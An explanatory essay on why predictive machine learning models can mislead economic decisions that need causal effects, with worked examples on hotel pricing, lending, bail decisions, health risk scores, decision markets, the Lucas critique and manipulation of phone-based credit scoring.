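# Causality versus correlation in machine learning models used for economic decisions

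## What separates predicting an outcome from knowing what changes it?

Machine learning methods find patterns in past data and use them to predict something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or how many rooms a hotel will sell on Friday. A pattern that helps with such predictions is called a predictive association, or loosely a correlation, and it can be useful whatever produced it. Many economic decisions, such as setting a price, offering a loan or funding a training scheme, also require knowing what the action itself will change. An action's causal effect is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Statisticians call the action a treatment, a term borrowed from medicine, even when it is a price or a loan. The same records can support an excellent prediction and a badly wrong estimate of the causal effect because of how predictive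 models are built.

### What training rewards

In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that matters most here, an analyst starts with past cases for which both some characteristics X and an outcome Y were recorded. An algorithm adjusts a formula to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, typically by minimizing the average squared error. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, the predictions approach E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with characteristics x. The analyst then tests the formula on cases held back from training, called the test set. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey 2019) describes the usual standard, by which a model is good if and only if it predicts well on the test set. Most of these methods make only two substantive assumptions, that the observations are independent and that X and Y have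 the same joint distribution in the test set as in training.

This procedure uses any feature that lowers the average error, regardless of why X and Y go together. Athey gives the example of an algorithm that labels animals in videos. If for some years more cats than dogs have appeared beside pianos, a piano in the picture helps to predict a cat, until dogs at the piano become a fad. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the mechanism formally. If a feature has no causal effect on the outcome but correlates with it in the training environment, the error-minimising formula will use it, and will do worse wherever the correlation is different. This step is elementary and hard to dispute, though Fokoué also uses it to support a much broader indictment of AI.

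### Two outcomes, one of them missing

A causal effect is the difference between a person's outcome with a treatment (T = 1) and without it (T = 0). For a jobseeker considering a training scheme, these two potential outcomes are next year's earnings with the training, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because only one of the two outcomes occurs. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026, *Causal Foundation Models*). *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) traces the potential outcomes framework to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised trials in the 1920s, which the statistician Donald Rubin later built on.

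Researchers can't observe individual effects, so they estimate averages. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean over everyone. The conditional effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the mean among people who share the characteristics x. The two can differ widely. If a training scheme raises earnings by 2,000 for half its trainees and lowers them by 2,000 for the other half, its average effect is zero, but the conditional effects are 2,000 and −2,000 when x distinguishes the two halves.

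The notation depends on two assumptions, which *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly. The treatment must be one well-defined thing, and one person's outcome must not depend on whether anyone else is treated. A small training course probably meets the second condition, but a national one probably doesn't, because its graduates compete with each other for the same vacancies.

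The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a second notation, which distinguishes observing a treatment from imposing it. E[Y | T = 1] is the average outcome among those who received the treatment. E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the average outcome if everyone were given it, which equals E[Y(1)]. Stith and colleagues illustrate the difference with doctors who reserve an intensive treatment for high-risk patients. Nearly all the patients with T = 1 are therefore very ill. Under do(T = 1), low-risk patients get the treatment too, which changes the average outcome. A model trained on the hospital's records estimates E[Y | T = 1], but a health service deciding whether to extend the treatment to everyone needs E[Y | do(T = 1)].

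### A hotel that charges more on busy nights

Athey explains the distinction with hotel prices. A hotel chain can estimate how full its competitors are from their posted prices, because high prices go with full hotels. It can't use that correlation alone to work out what would happen if it raised its own prices by 5 percent across the board. That is a question about a causal effect, and nobody would expect the increase to bring in more guests. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) extends the example to a proposed luxury tax on rooms, which would appear to fill hotels if the correlation were read as an effect. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, a study of bookings at nine European hotels over about 14 months, describes the correlation as widely documented in the industry and attributes it to managers raising prices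 when demand is high.

Suppose a hotel has records for 50 busy nights and 50 quiet ones. Its manager charged 200 on the busy nights and 100 on the quiet ones, with a few exceptions each way.

| Type of night | Price | Nights on record | Rooms sold per night | Revenue per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100 | 5 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Busy | 200 | 45 | 70 | 14,000 |
| Quiet | 100 | 45 | 40 | 4,000 |
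| Quiet | 200 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst trains a model with price as its only feature. The hotel sold an average of (45 × 70 + 5 × 0) / 50 = 63 rooms on nights priced at 200, which is 15 more than the average of (5 × 120 + 45 × 40) / 50 = 48 on nights priced at 100. The model therefore predicts revenue of 12,600 a night at 200 and 4,800 at 100. An owner who assumes that price caused this difference will charge 200 every night.

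The figures are correct as predictions. If all one knows about a night is that the manager charged 200, then 63 rooms is the best guess. But the figures become misleading when the owner changes the price. Raising it from 100 to 200 reduces sales by 50 rooms on a busy night and 40 on a quiet one, an average of 45. A uniform price of 200 would sell 35 rooms a night and earn 7,000, while a uniform price of 100 would sell 80 and earn 8,000. The manager's existing pricing earned 8,700 a night, so following the model and always charging 200 would cost the hotel 1,700 a night.

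The misleading 15 combines the effect of the price with a difference in demand. Of the 50 high-price nights, 45 were busy, so the hotel would have sold an average of 112 rooms on those nights if the manager had charged 100. Charging 200 therefore reduced sales by 49 rooms a night. But at the low price, those nights would have sold 64 more rooms than the other nights, which averaged 48. Subtracting the loss of 49 from 64 leaves 15. Statisticians call the 64 selection bias, and here it is large enough to make raising the price appear to increase sales.

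The usual check, testing the model on further nights priced by the same manager, would favour the mistaken model over a causally correct one. The mistaken model's typical error (the root of the average squared error) would be about 22.5 rooms. A model that gave the causally correct answers, 35 rooms at 200 and 80 at 100, would have a typical error of about 37.6. Athey makes the general point that where prices and quantities rise together, a model with the true effect in it must fit such a test set worse, and its advantage appears only when the firm actually changes its prices. Collecting more data would not help either, because even a million nights under the same manager would still average 63 rooms at 200 and 48 at 100.

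Knowing the correct effect of price on bookings is not enough to choose a price. Charging 200 instead of 100 sells fewer rooms on both types of night, but raises revenue only on busy nights. The best rule is to charge 200 on busy nights and 100 on quiet ones, which earns 9,000 a night. Finding that rule requires the effect of price on each type of night as well as the room rates. In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) treat prediction, causal inference and decision as three separate mathematical problems. Prediction seeks the smallest predictive error, causal inference seeks the average of Y(1) − Y(0), and decision seeks the action with the smallest expected loss. They worry about "target substitution", in which an AI system asked whether a treatment reduces mortality fits a predictive model and reports the treatment's coefficient. The hotel owner makes the same substitution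 by treating the prediction of 63 rooms as a reason to charge 200.

If the data include whether each night was busy or quiet, the analyst can estimate how price affects demand by comparing busy nights with other busy nights and quiet nights with other quiet nights. This works because nothing else affected both price and demand in this invented hotel. Analysts can rarely be sure of that with real hotels.

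### What a coin toss does

If the manager had instead tossed a coin every night to choose the price, high prices would have fallen on busy and quiet nights about equally often. On average, the hotel would have sold (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 rooms a night at 200 and (120 + 40) / 2 = 80 at 100. The unadjusted difference, minus 45, would be the true average effect, even if nobody had recorded or considered which nights were busy.

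Chernozhukov and colleagues state this as a theorem. Random assignment makes T independent of Y(1) and Y(0), so the average outcome among the treated, E[Y | T = 1], equals E[Y(1)], and the average among the untreated, E[Y | T = 0], equals E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two averages is then the average effect. By chance, the coin may assign one price to a few more busy nights than the other, but this sampling error shrinks as the number of nights grows, whereas selection bias does not.

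A real experiment illustrates how little random assignment leaves to correct. In the 1980s the US Department of Labor randomly assigned people claiming unemployment benefit in Pennsylvania either to the existing rules or to one of several schemes that paid a cash bonus for finding a job quickly and keeping it. By simply comparing averages, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate that one of the schemes reduced time out of work by about 8 percent. Their three other estimates, which adjust for claimants' characteristics, are also around 8 percent. The researchers attribute the small differences between the estimates to slight imbalances between the groups. In the hotel example, by contrast, adjusting for a single characteristic moved the estimate from plus 15 to minus 45.

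Even in a randomised experiment, the treatment given to one unit must not affect the outcomes of others. The study of nine European hotels estimates that roughly a third of customers at the largest hotel were willing to delay booking in the hope of a better price. If that hotel set a new price at random every day, some customers who delayed because of Monday's high price would book on Tuesday, so comparing the two days' sales would mix the effects of both prices.

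### Drawing the causes

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. The geneticist Sewall Wright and the economist Philip Wright drew early versions a century ago, and Pearl developed them into a general theory. The invented hotel needs only three arrows: from type of night to price, from type of night to rooms sold, and from price to rooms sold. The operation do(price = 200) deletes every arrow that points into price, fixes price at 200, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. Before the deletion, two paths connect price and rooms sold. The direct arrow is the effect of price on rooms sold. The other path runs backwards from price to type of night and then forwards to rooms sold, and it produces an association that is not part of that effect.

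Economists have been slow to adopt causal graphs. Imbens complains that the literature on them relies on toy models, and that researchers can use them to answer a causal question only if they already know how the world works and can draw the full graph. This is a fair objection to using graphs to discover causes, but they are still the quickest way to see how an association can arise without the effect it suggests. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) lists confounding, reverse causation and selection as possible sources of such associations, and notes that minimising average error does not separate them from causal signals.

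Confounding occurs when some factor, the confounder, influences both treatment and outcome, as in the invented hotel example. Chernozhukov and colleagues found a real case in data on 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon. They compared each car's price with its sales rank, a public proxy for sales, and could not rule out that more expensive cars sold slightly better. Raising a car's price would probably still reduce its sales. A well-known brand or a character from a popular TV show increases sales at any given price and also leads the seller to charge more, so expensive cars can sell well despite their price. When the researchers accounted for brand, product category and physical size, the estimated relation turned negative, as one would expect if confounding had been hiding the effect, though they may not have accounted for every confounder.

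In reverse causation, the supposed outcome affects the supposed cause. Many hotels use yield management software, which raises the price as rooms fill up, so sales drive prices. Suppose every night of the year were equally attractive to guests. Some nights would still book up early by chance, the software would raise the price of their remaining rooms, and price and occupancy would rise together in the records. Grouping the nights by season would not remove this correlation, because season does not cause it.

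The last and least intuitive source is selection on a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases with a particular value of the collider can create an association between two unrelated things. Suppose 400 people apply to a bank, 100 for each combination of high or low income and good or poor repayment history, so that income and history are unrelated. The bank approves the 300 who have a high income, a good history or both. Half of the approved applicants with high incomes have a good history, but all of those with low incomes do, because otherwise the bank would have rejected them. An analyst who sees only the approved loans will find that high income predicts a poor history. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a similar example about Hollywood. In their model, talent and friendliness are unrelated but both help an actor succeed, so among actors successful enough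 to stay, the friendlier ones are on average less talented. A casting agent could use friendliness to predict talent among these actors, but being rude would not make an actor more talented. Econometricians call this problem Heckman selection bias, after James Heckman.

Adding more variables to an analysis doesn't always reduce bias, because holding a collider fixed creates a false association, whereas holding a confounder fixed removes one. Economists have argued over this problem in studies of the pay gap between men and women. Some compare men and women with the same education and occupation. Others object that education and occupation are partly results of discrimination, so holding them fixed may introduce selection bias. In a simple model by Chernozhukov and colleagues, the comparison within occupations isolates discrimination in setting wages, while the raw gap also includes discrimination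 in access to education and jobs, and differences in which jobs people prefer. That result depends on the causal links they assumed. If an unrecorded trait such as ability affects both occupation and pay, the comparison within occupations is biased, and economists can't tell from the wage records alone whether this is the case.

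## When is a prediction enough for an economic decision?

The model that misled the hotel's owner about prices would work for deciding how many cleaners to schedule. Once the manager has set Friday's price at 200, the best guess is that 63 rooms will be booked, and the number of cleaners on duty won't change that. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that economists have neglected decisions like this one because they tend to assume that policy always depends on a causal effect.

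### The umbrella and the rain dance

"Prediction Policy Problems" (Kleinberg et al., 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds before leaving for work and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying the umbrella, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in five, whatever causes the rain.

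The general version starts from a payoff π that depends on a decision X₀ and an outcome Y. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is what the decision is worth with the outcome held fixed. Its size usually depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating it takes a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the decision on the outcome. For the umbrella this effect is zero and only the forecast matters. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set the first term to zero, because the dance is worth nothing except through the rain it brings. (The dancers' fee is a direct cost, but nobody needs a weather forecast to work it out.)

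To set its price, a hotel needs both a forecast of bookings and an estimate of how price affects them. Revenue is the price p times the rooms sold Q, so a small price increase changes revenue by Q + p × dQ/dp per unit of price. On a busy night at the invented hotel, raising the price from 100 to 200 loses 50 bookings, or half a booking for each extra 1 charged if the loss is steady. The hotel sells 120 rooms at a price of 100, so charging 1 more gains about 120 from the higher price and loses about 50 from lost bookings, and the manager should raise the price. On a quiet night, the same increase gains 40 and loses 40, so the manager should leave the price alone. A forecast of bookings at the current price gives the gains of 120 and 40, but calculating the losses requires knowing the effect of price on bookings.

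When the second term is zero, the formula behind the forecast doesn't have to describe any cause. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates a coefficient of 1 on one variable, with almost no uncertainty, and a coefficient of 4 on another, give or take 10. Ordinary least squares, the standard method in economics, keeps the 4 because it is unbiased. A forecaster would do better to shrink it towards zero, which adds some bias but removes a lot of noise. Machine learning methods do this systematically, using held-back data to decide how much to shrink the coefficients. This improves the forecasts, but the coefficients can no longer be assumed to be unbiased.

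The formula also assumes that the decision-maker already knows π. Knowing that an umbrella keeps people dry is causal knowledge, though it is too familiar to need a study. A pure prediction problem is therefore one in which the causal part is already known, and in real cases somebody has to check that it is.

### Hip and knee replacements

Kleinberg and colleagues' main application is hip and knee replacement. About 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, have this surgery each year, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers take the medical benefit to survivors as known, so they only need to predict who will die within the year.

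They used the records of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010. Of these, 1.4 percent died in the first month, possibly from the surgery, and another 4.2 percent died in the following eleven months. The researchers left out the first month's deaths to keep the operation's effect on survival out of the forecast. They trained a model on two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest.

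The average death rate was 4.2 percent, which suggests that few of these operations are wasted, but the deaths were heavily concentrated among patients with high predicted risk. In the riskiest 1 percent, 43.5 percent died in the window. (The paper's text gives 56 percent, but only the 43.5 percent in its results table is consistent with its statement that this group accounted for a tenth of the futile operations.) The researchers simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to eligible patients of median risk who had not had surgery. Across all of Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four in five of those who lost their place.

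Whether it is better to reallocate operations from the riskiest patients to others depends on how much each group gains from a new joint, which is a causal effect. If the riskiest patients were also in the most pain, operating on them might be right. Kleinberg and colleagues found that physical therapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. The prediction is good enough to identify operations that deserve a second look, but it can't establish on its own that reallocating them would leave patients better off.

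### Prediction as an aim in its own right

In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) proposes accurate prediction as a scientific goal for economics, alongside explanation. The case rests largely on successful uses of machine learning. Models have predicted consumer demand from scanner data better than standard econometric models, predicted unemployment over short horizons better than expert forecasters, and helped tax authorities find likely evaders.

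A prediction is enough for some of these examples but not others. A household deciding how much to save can treat an unemployment forecast as it would a weather forecast. But Pereira also says better demand models help with pricing, which is where the hotel's accurate model went wrong. A tax authority that wants more revenue needs to know what an audit will change as well as who is evading. Pereira acknowledges that predictive models can fail when policy changes and people adapt, and presents prediction as a complement to causal analysis, so the proposal still needs a way to tell which decisions a prediction can support.

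Athey accepts that prediction policy problems exist, but describes several gaps that can remain between a good prediction and a good decision. The people most at risk may not be those who would benefit most from help, and borrowers may change their behaviour once they learn what raises their credit score. Another gap concerns fairness. An employer who uses predictions to choose whom to interview will invite some unsuitable people and reject some suitable ones. In general, the employer can't make both error rates equal across two groups of applicants, and has to choose which to equalise. A simpler model also doesn't always help people understand a decision. If a model of children's schooling includes parents' education but omits their income, the weight on education will partly reflect income, and anyone reading the model will overrate the importance of education.

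### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A bank that knows what it earns on a good loan and loses on a bad one needs only the chance that an applicant will repay. In this respect, lending resembles deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. But the bank needs to forecast Y(1), repayment if given the loan, for every applicant, and it has observed Y(1) only for people it lent to (T = 1). This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

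Suppose 100 applicants have no credit history, and a loan officer lends to the 20 who impress her at interview. Eighteen of them repay, so a model trained on the bank's records predicts that 90 percent of applicants without a history will repay. If half of the other 80 would have repaid, the true rate for all 100 is 58 percent. A bank that replaced the officer with the model and lent to all 100 would expect 10 defaults and get 42. Testing the model on loans held back from training would not reveal the problem, because the officer chose those borrowers too.

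*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) trains a model on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges are supposed to decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail by predicting whether they will appear in court. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. But nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared, and judges may have used information missing from the files to jail those most likely to miss court.

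The researchers address this problem by using the differences in strictness between judges. Within a given courthouse and period, the assignment of cases to judges is close to random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, because these defendants' later behaviour is on record, and consider which of them a stricter judge should also have jailed. This only adds people to jail, so the researchers never have to guess how someone already in jail would have behaved if released.

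Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher, which cut missed court appearances by 18.7 percent. Jailing defendants starting with those at highest predicted risk would have achieved the same cut while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points. The stricter judges instead jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk.

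The study's better-known figures are less certain. If the model's ranking replaced the judges' decisions entirely, failures to appear would fall by 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would fall by 41.8 percent with no more failures. This simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to infer their behaviour from that of released defendants with similar files. They report broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that was not in the files. They also found that a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, which suggests that judges' departures from their usual practice were mostly noise. A later paper by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports a narrower claim. It estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting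 misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

So judging the predictions required nearly random assignment, even though the law defines the problem as pure prediction. A lender could use the same method if applications reached strict and lenient loan officers more or less by chance.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A forecast can also be accurate but about the wrong outcome. Many US health systems give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, whom they choose using commercial risk scores. By industry estimates, tools that produce such scores cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital, along with their medical records.

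The developers trained the tool to predict the cost of a patient's care, which is easy to get from insurance claims, as a substitute for how ill the patient would be. But cost also depends on access to care. In this sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12 percent more. A score that predicts cost well will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

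Checking the cost predictions against actual costs would not have exposed this. The researchers found it because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They also point out that choosing patients for such a programme is a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the sickest patients will benefit most. The tool therefore used cost as a substitute for illness and illness as a substitute for benefit, and correcting the label fixes only the first substitution.

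### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A conditional forecast, such as "unemployment if the central bank cuts interest rates", is easy to mistake for an estimate of the cut's effect because it mentions the cut. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. Without a cut, unemployment would be 7 percent in a weak economy and 4 percent in a strong one, and a cut lowers it by half a point in either case. The central bank knows which state the economy is in, and cuts rates nine times out of ten when it is weak and one time in ten when it is strong. An outsider who makes the best possible forecast from public information will expect unemployment of 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 6.2 percent if the bank cuts, and 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3 percent if it doesn't. The forecast is 1.9 points higher with a cut, even though the cut itself lowers unemployment by half a point.

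Economists have argued about this most directly over decision markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if some event happens, so the price works as a forecast. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless a stated condition comes true. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson suggests comparing such prices to advise on decisions, including whether the Federal Reserve should raise rates. He calls government by this method futarchy. The slides already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

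The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that futarchy, the use of prediction markets to make decisions, fails because prices can reflect what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. If a board fires its chief executive, for example, that may reveal something about the state of the company or the board's intentions, and traders will price it in. Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that committing in advance to take the option with the higher price doesn't solve the problem. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The coin whose contract trades higher gets flipped, and its contract pays $1 for heads. Traders in the other coin get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover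 that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, B won't be flipped, and the trader will get a refund.

Dynomight also proves that no payout rule fixes this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders could agree about how likely cancellation is and about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead, but disagree about how the coin would have landed in the cancelled cases. Any contract would be worth the same to both, so its price can't reflect their disagreement.

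In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. A reader of Dynomight's ran the two-coin market with actual traders, who did bid B far above A, but by the close they had learned which kind of coin B was and the prices were right. Dynomight then proposed a version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that coin B's type is revealed, so half the time the market closes before anyone knows the type. A trader breaks even on B at about 74 cents, and a decision by price would flip the worse coin. B would be priced above A even if its chance of being the always-heads coin were only 43 percent. Hanson agrees that prices would be badly biased here, and recommends holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third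 option.

That remedy works because traders learn nothing new from a choice that depends only on the latest price. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* adds further safeguards, such as letting insiders trade and randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the proposals that a market would have approved. A commenter there asked whether the prices would then have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, which seems right, since ordinary rejections still carry information. Theorists of these markets also arrived at randomisation, but for a different reason. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), always taking the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward honest forecasts, whereas choosing at random with a strong bias towards the best can. The drawback, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, is that the decision-maker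 must sometimes take an option with a worse forecast.

Hanson seems right that an organisation could design a market that largely avoids the bias, at least if it lets the market decide. But most of the decisions for which people want conditional forecasts don't meet that condition. A central bank, for example, has confidential data, uses its own judgement and keeps learning until the day it votes, so Dynomight's objection still applies to an outsider's conditional forecasts about its decisions.

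Whether a prediction is enough matters more now that good forecasts are easy to get. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed ten professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, small enough to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. But these results are for forecasts of events. Typical questions in the *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a given date. A decision's effect on a single firm or person can't be checked this way, because we never see what would have happened under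 the other choice, though a contest could score forecasts of a randomised experiment's results. A firm can ask an AI forecaster what its sales will be if it cuts its price. The more accurate the answer, the closer it will be to average sales when similar firms cut prices. Firms often cut prices because demand is weak, so the answer can reflect weak demand as well as the effect of the cut.

### A sealed envelope

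One way to tell whether a decision needs only a prediction is to imagine already knowing the true value of the number being forecast. A prediction is enough if that value would stay the same whatever the decision-maker did next, and if knowing it would settle the choice.

A prediction is enough when the decision won't change the predicted outcome and that outcome is what the decision-maker needs to know. A forecast of Friday's bookings at a posted price is enough to decide how many cleaners to schedule, but not to set the price, because changing the price could change the bookings. A prediction of what a jobseeker would earn without a training scheme isn't enough to decide whether to offer them a place, because it doesn't measure what the training would add. Predicting whether an applicant would repay a particular loan is enough if the terms are fixed. If the bank is also choosing the interest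 rate, it isn't enough, because a higher rate might itself cause a default. Even when a prediction would be enough, the bank needs usable records to make it. It should check whether it has outcomes for the sort of people it used to reject, and whether the recorded outcome is the one it cares about.

A useful test of a conditional forecast is whether the forecaster would change the number on learning that the decision maker had tossed a coin. If the outsider learned that the central bank had done so, the 6.2 percent forecast would fall to 5.0 and the 4.3 percent forecast would rise to 5.5. The revised forecasts would show the half-point benefit of cutting rates.

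## Why do learned patterns break when people act on them?

If the owner of the invented hotel follows the misleading model and charges 200 every night, the model's forecast of 63 rooms will be wrong even though the guests haven't changed. The forecast depended on the manager's habit of charging the high price mostly on busy nights, and the owner has dropped that habit.

Retraining the model on the new records corrects the forecast but not the decision. The model now predicts 35 rooms sold at 200, which brings in 7,000 a night. The new records contain no nights at 100, so for that price the owner relies on the manager's old records, which show revenue of only 4,800. Charging 200 still looks better, even though charging 100 every night would earn more.

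When a lender replaces a credit score, the new score changes who gets offered credit and who accepts, which makes the risk of the customers who accept hard to assess. Athey notes that lenders may keep a scoring model fixed for this reason. But keeping it fixed also gives people time to learn how it works and adapt to it.

### Inflation that people come to expect

The best-known case of such adaptation is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when prices rise quickly. By the early 1970s, the main econometric forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could forecast well and still give no useful information about the effects of a new policy.

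Lucas illustrated the argument with a model of suppliers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When that price rises unexpectedly, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown, which would justify producing more, or all prices have gone up, which would not. They assume a bit of both and produce somewhat more. Across the whole economy, this gives

output relative to trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

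Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so everyone expects 2 percent. Output is 1 percent above trend in years with 4 percent inflation, and 1 percent below in years with none. An economist who fits a line to these records will predict that 6 percent inflation raises output to 2 percent above trend. If the government aims for 6 percent every year, output will be 2 percent above trend until people come to expect 6 percent inflation. Output will then return to trend, with inflation still at 6 percent.

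The slope s can change too, because it depends on how much of a surprise price rise suppliers attribute to their own market. If local and economy-wide price surprises have equal variance, suppliers attribute half of the rise to their own market. If erratic policy triples the variance of the economy-wide surprises, they attribute only a quarter, and s falls by half.

According to the Lucas critique, the equations in an econometric model summarise the decisions people make given what they expect. A new policy changes what they expect, and so changes the equations. Forecasters can hide this problem by adjusting their equations after a run of errors, as Lucas observed. This keeps short-term forecasts accurate but doesn't show what a different policy would do.

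Lucas also showed that the errors could be large. When economists estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' equipment purchases, they treated the credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that when a credit that is usually off for five years and on for one takes effect, it raises the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this ratio somewhat.

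The historical evidence for the critique is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data, and found sizeable shifts in the equations for wages when the behaviour of inflation changed. These shifts came mainly around the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates from the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard examined the US Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in October 1979 and found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. He did find a substantial change in the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

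So a pattern fitted without modelling people's decisions, which economists call a reduced-form relationship, can survive a major policy change for a few years. One possible reason for the difference Blanchard found is that bond traders lose money immediately if they keep expecting the old policy, while many wages are fixed by contract. But a forecaster in 1979 could not have been sure which relationship would hold.

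### Phoning like a high earner

People can also adapt to a scoring rule by changing what it measures. Many lenders in Kenya offer small loans through smartphone apps and assess applicants partly by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

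The researchers tested a possible defence with 1,557 people in Nairobi. Regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them. In some weeks it paid participants regardless of what they did, to record their normal behaviour. In others, to measure how easily people could change each behaviour, it rewarded one randomly chosen action, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some responses were indirect. Participants rewarded for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

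The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use resembled that of high earners or people with another target characteristic. They compared two kinds of rule. The standard one used LASSO, a regression method that shrinks coefficients and drops weak predictors. High earners tended to make more calls, send fewer texts and receive more, so the rule for income rewarded those behaviours.

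The robust rule also accounted for how people would respond. In the simplest version of this model, someone who would normally make x calls, and earns b for each one, makes x + b/c calls, where c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. The researchers estimated that c was about 14 times as high for making calls as for sending texts. Their robust rule for income therefore kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for each text sent by almost three quarters. People also differ in how easily they can game a rule. The researchers estimated that participants at the 90th percentile of ability to do so found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. A lender therefore can't correct for gaming just by raising the required score, as it could if everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount.

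Some participants knew only which characteristic the app was looking for. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Once Björkegren and colleagues had shown someone the formula for a characteristic, they never gave that person a challenge for the same characteristic with the formula hidden. The table gives the typical error in payments, averaged over all characteristics.

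| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

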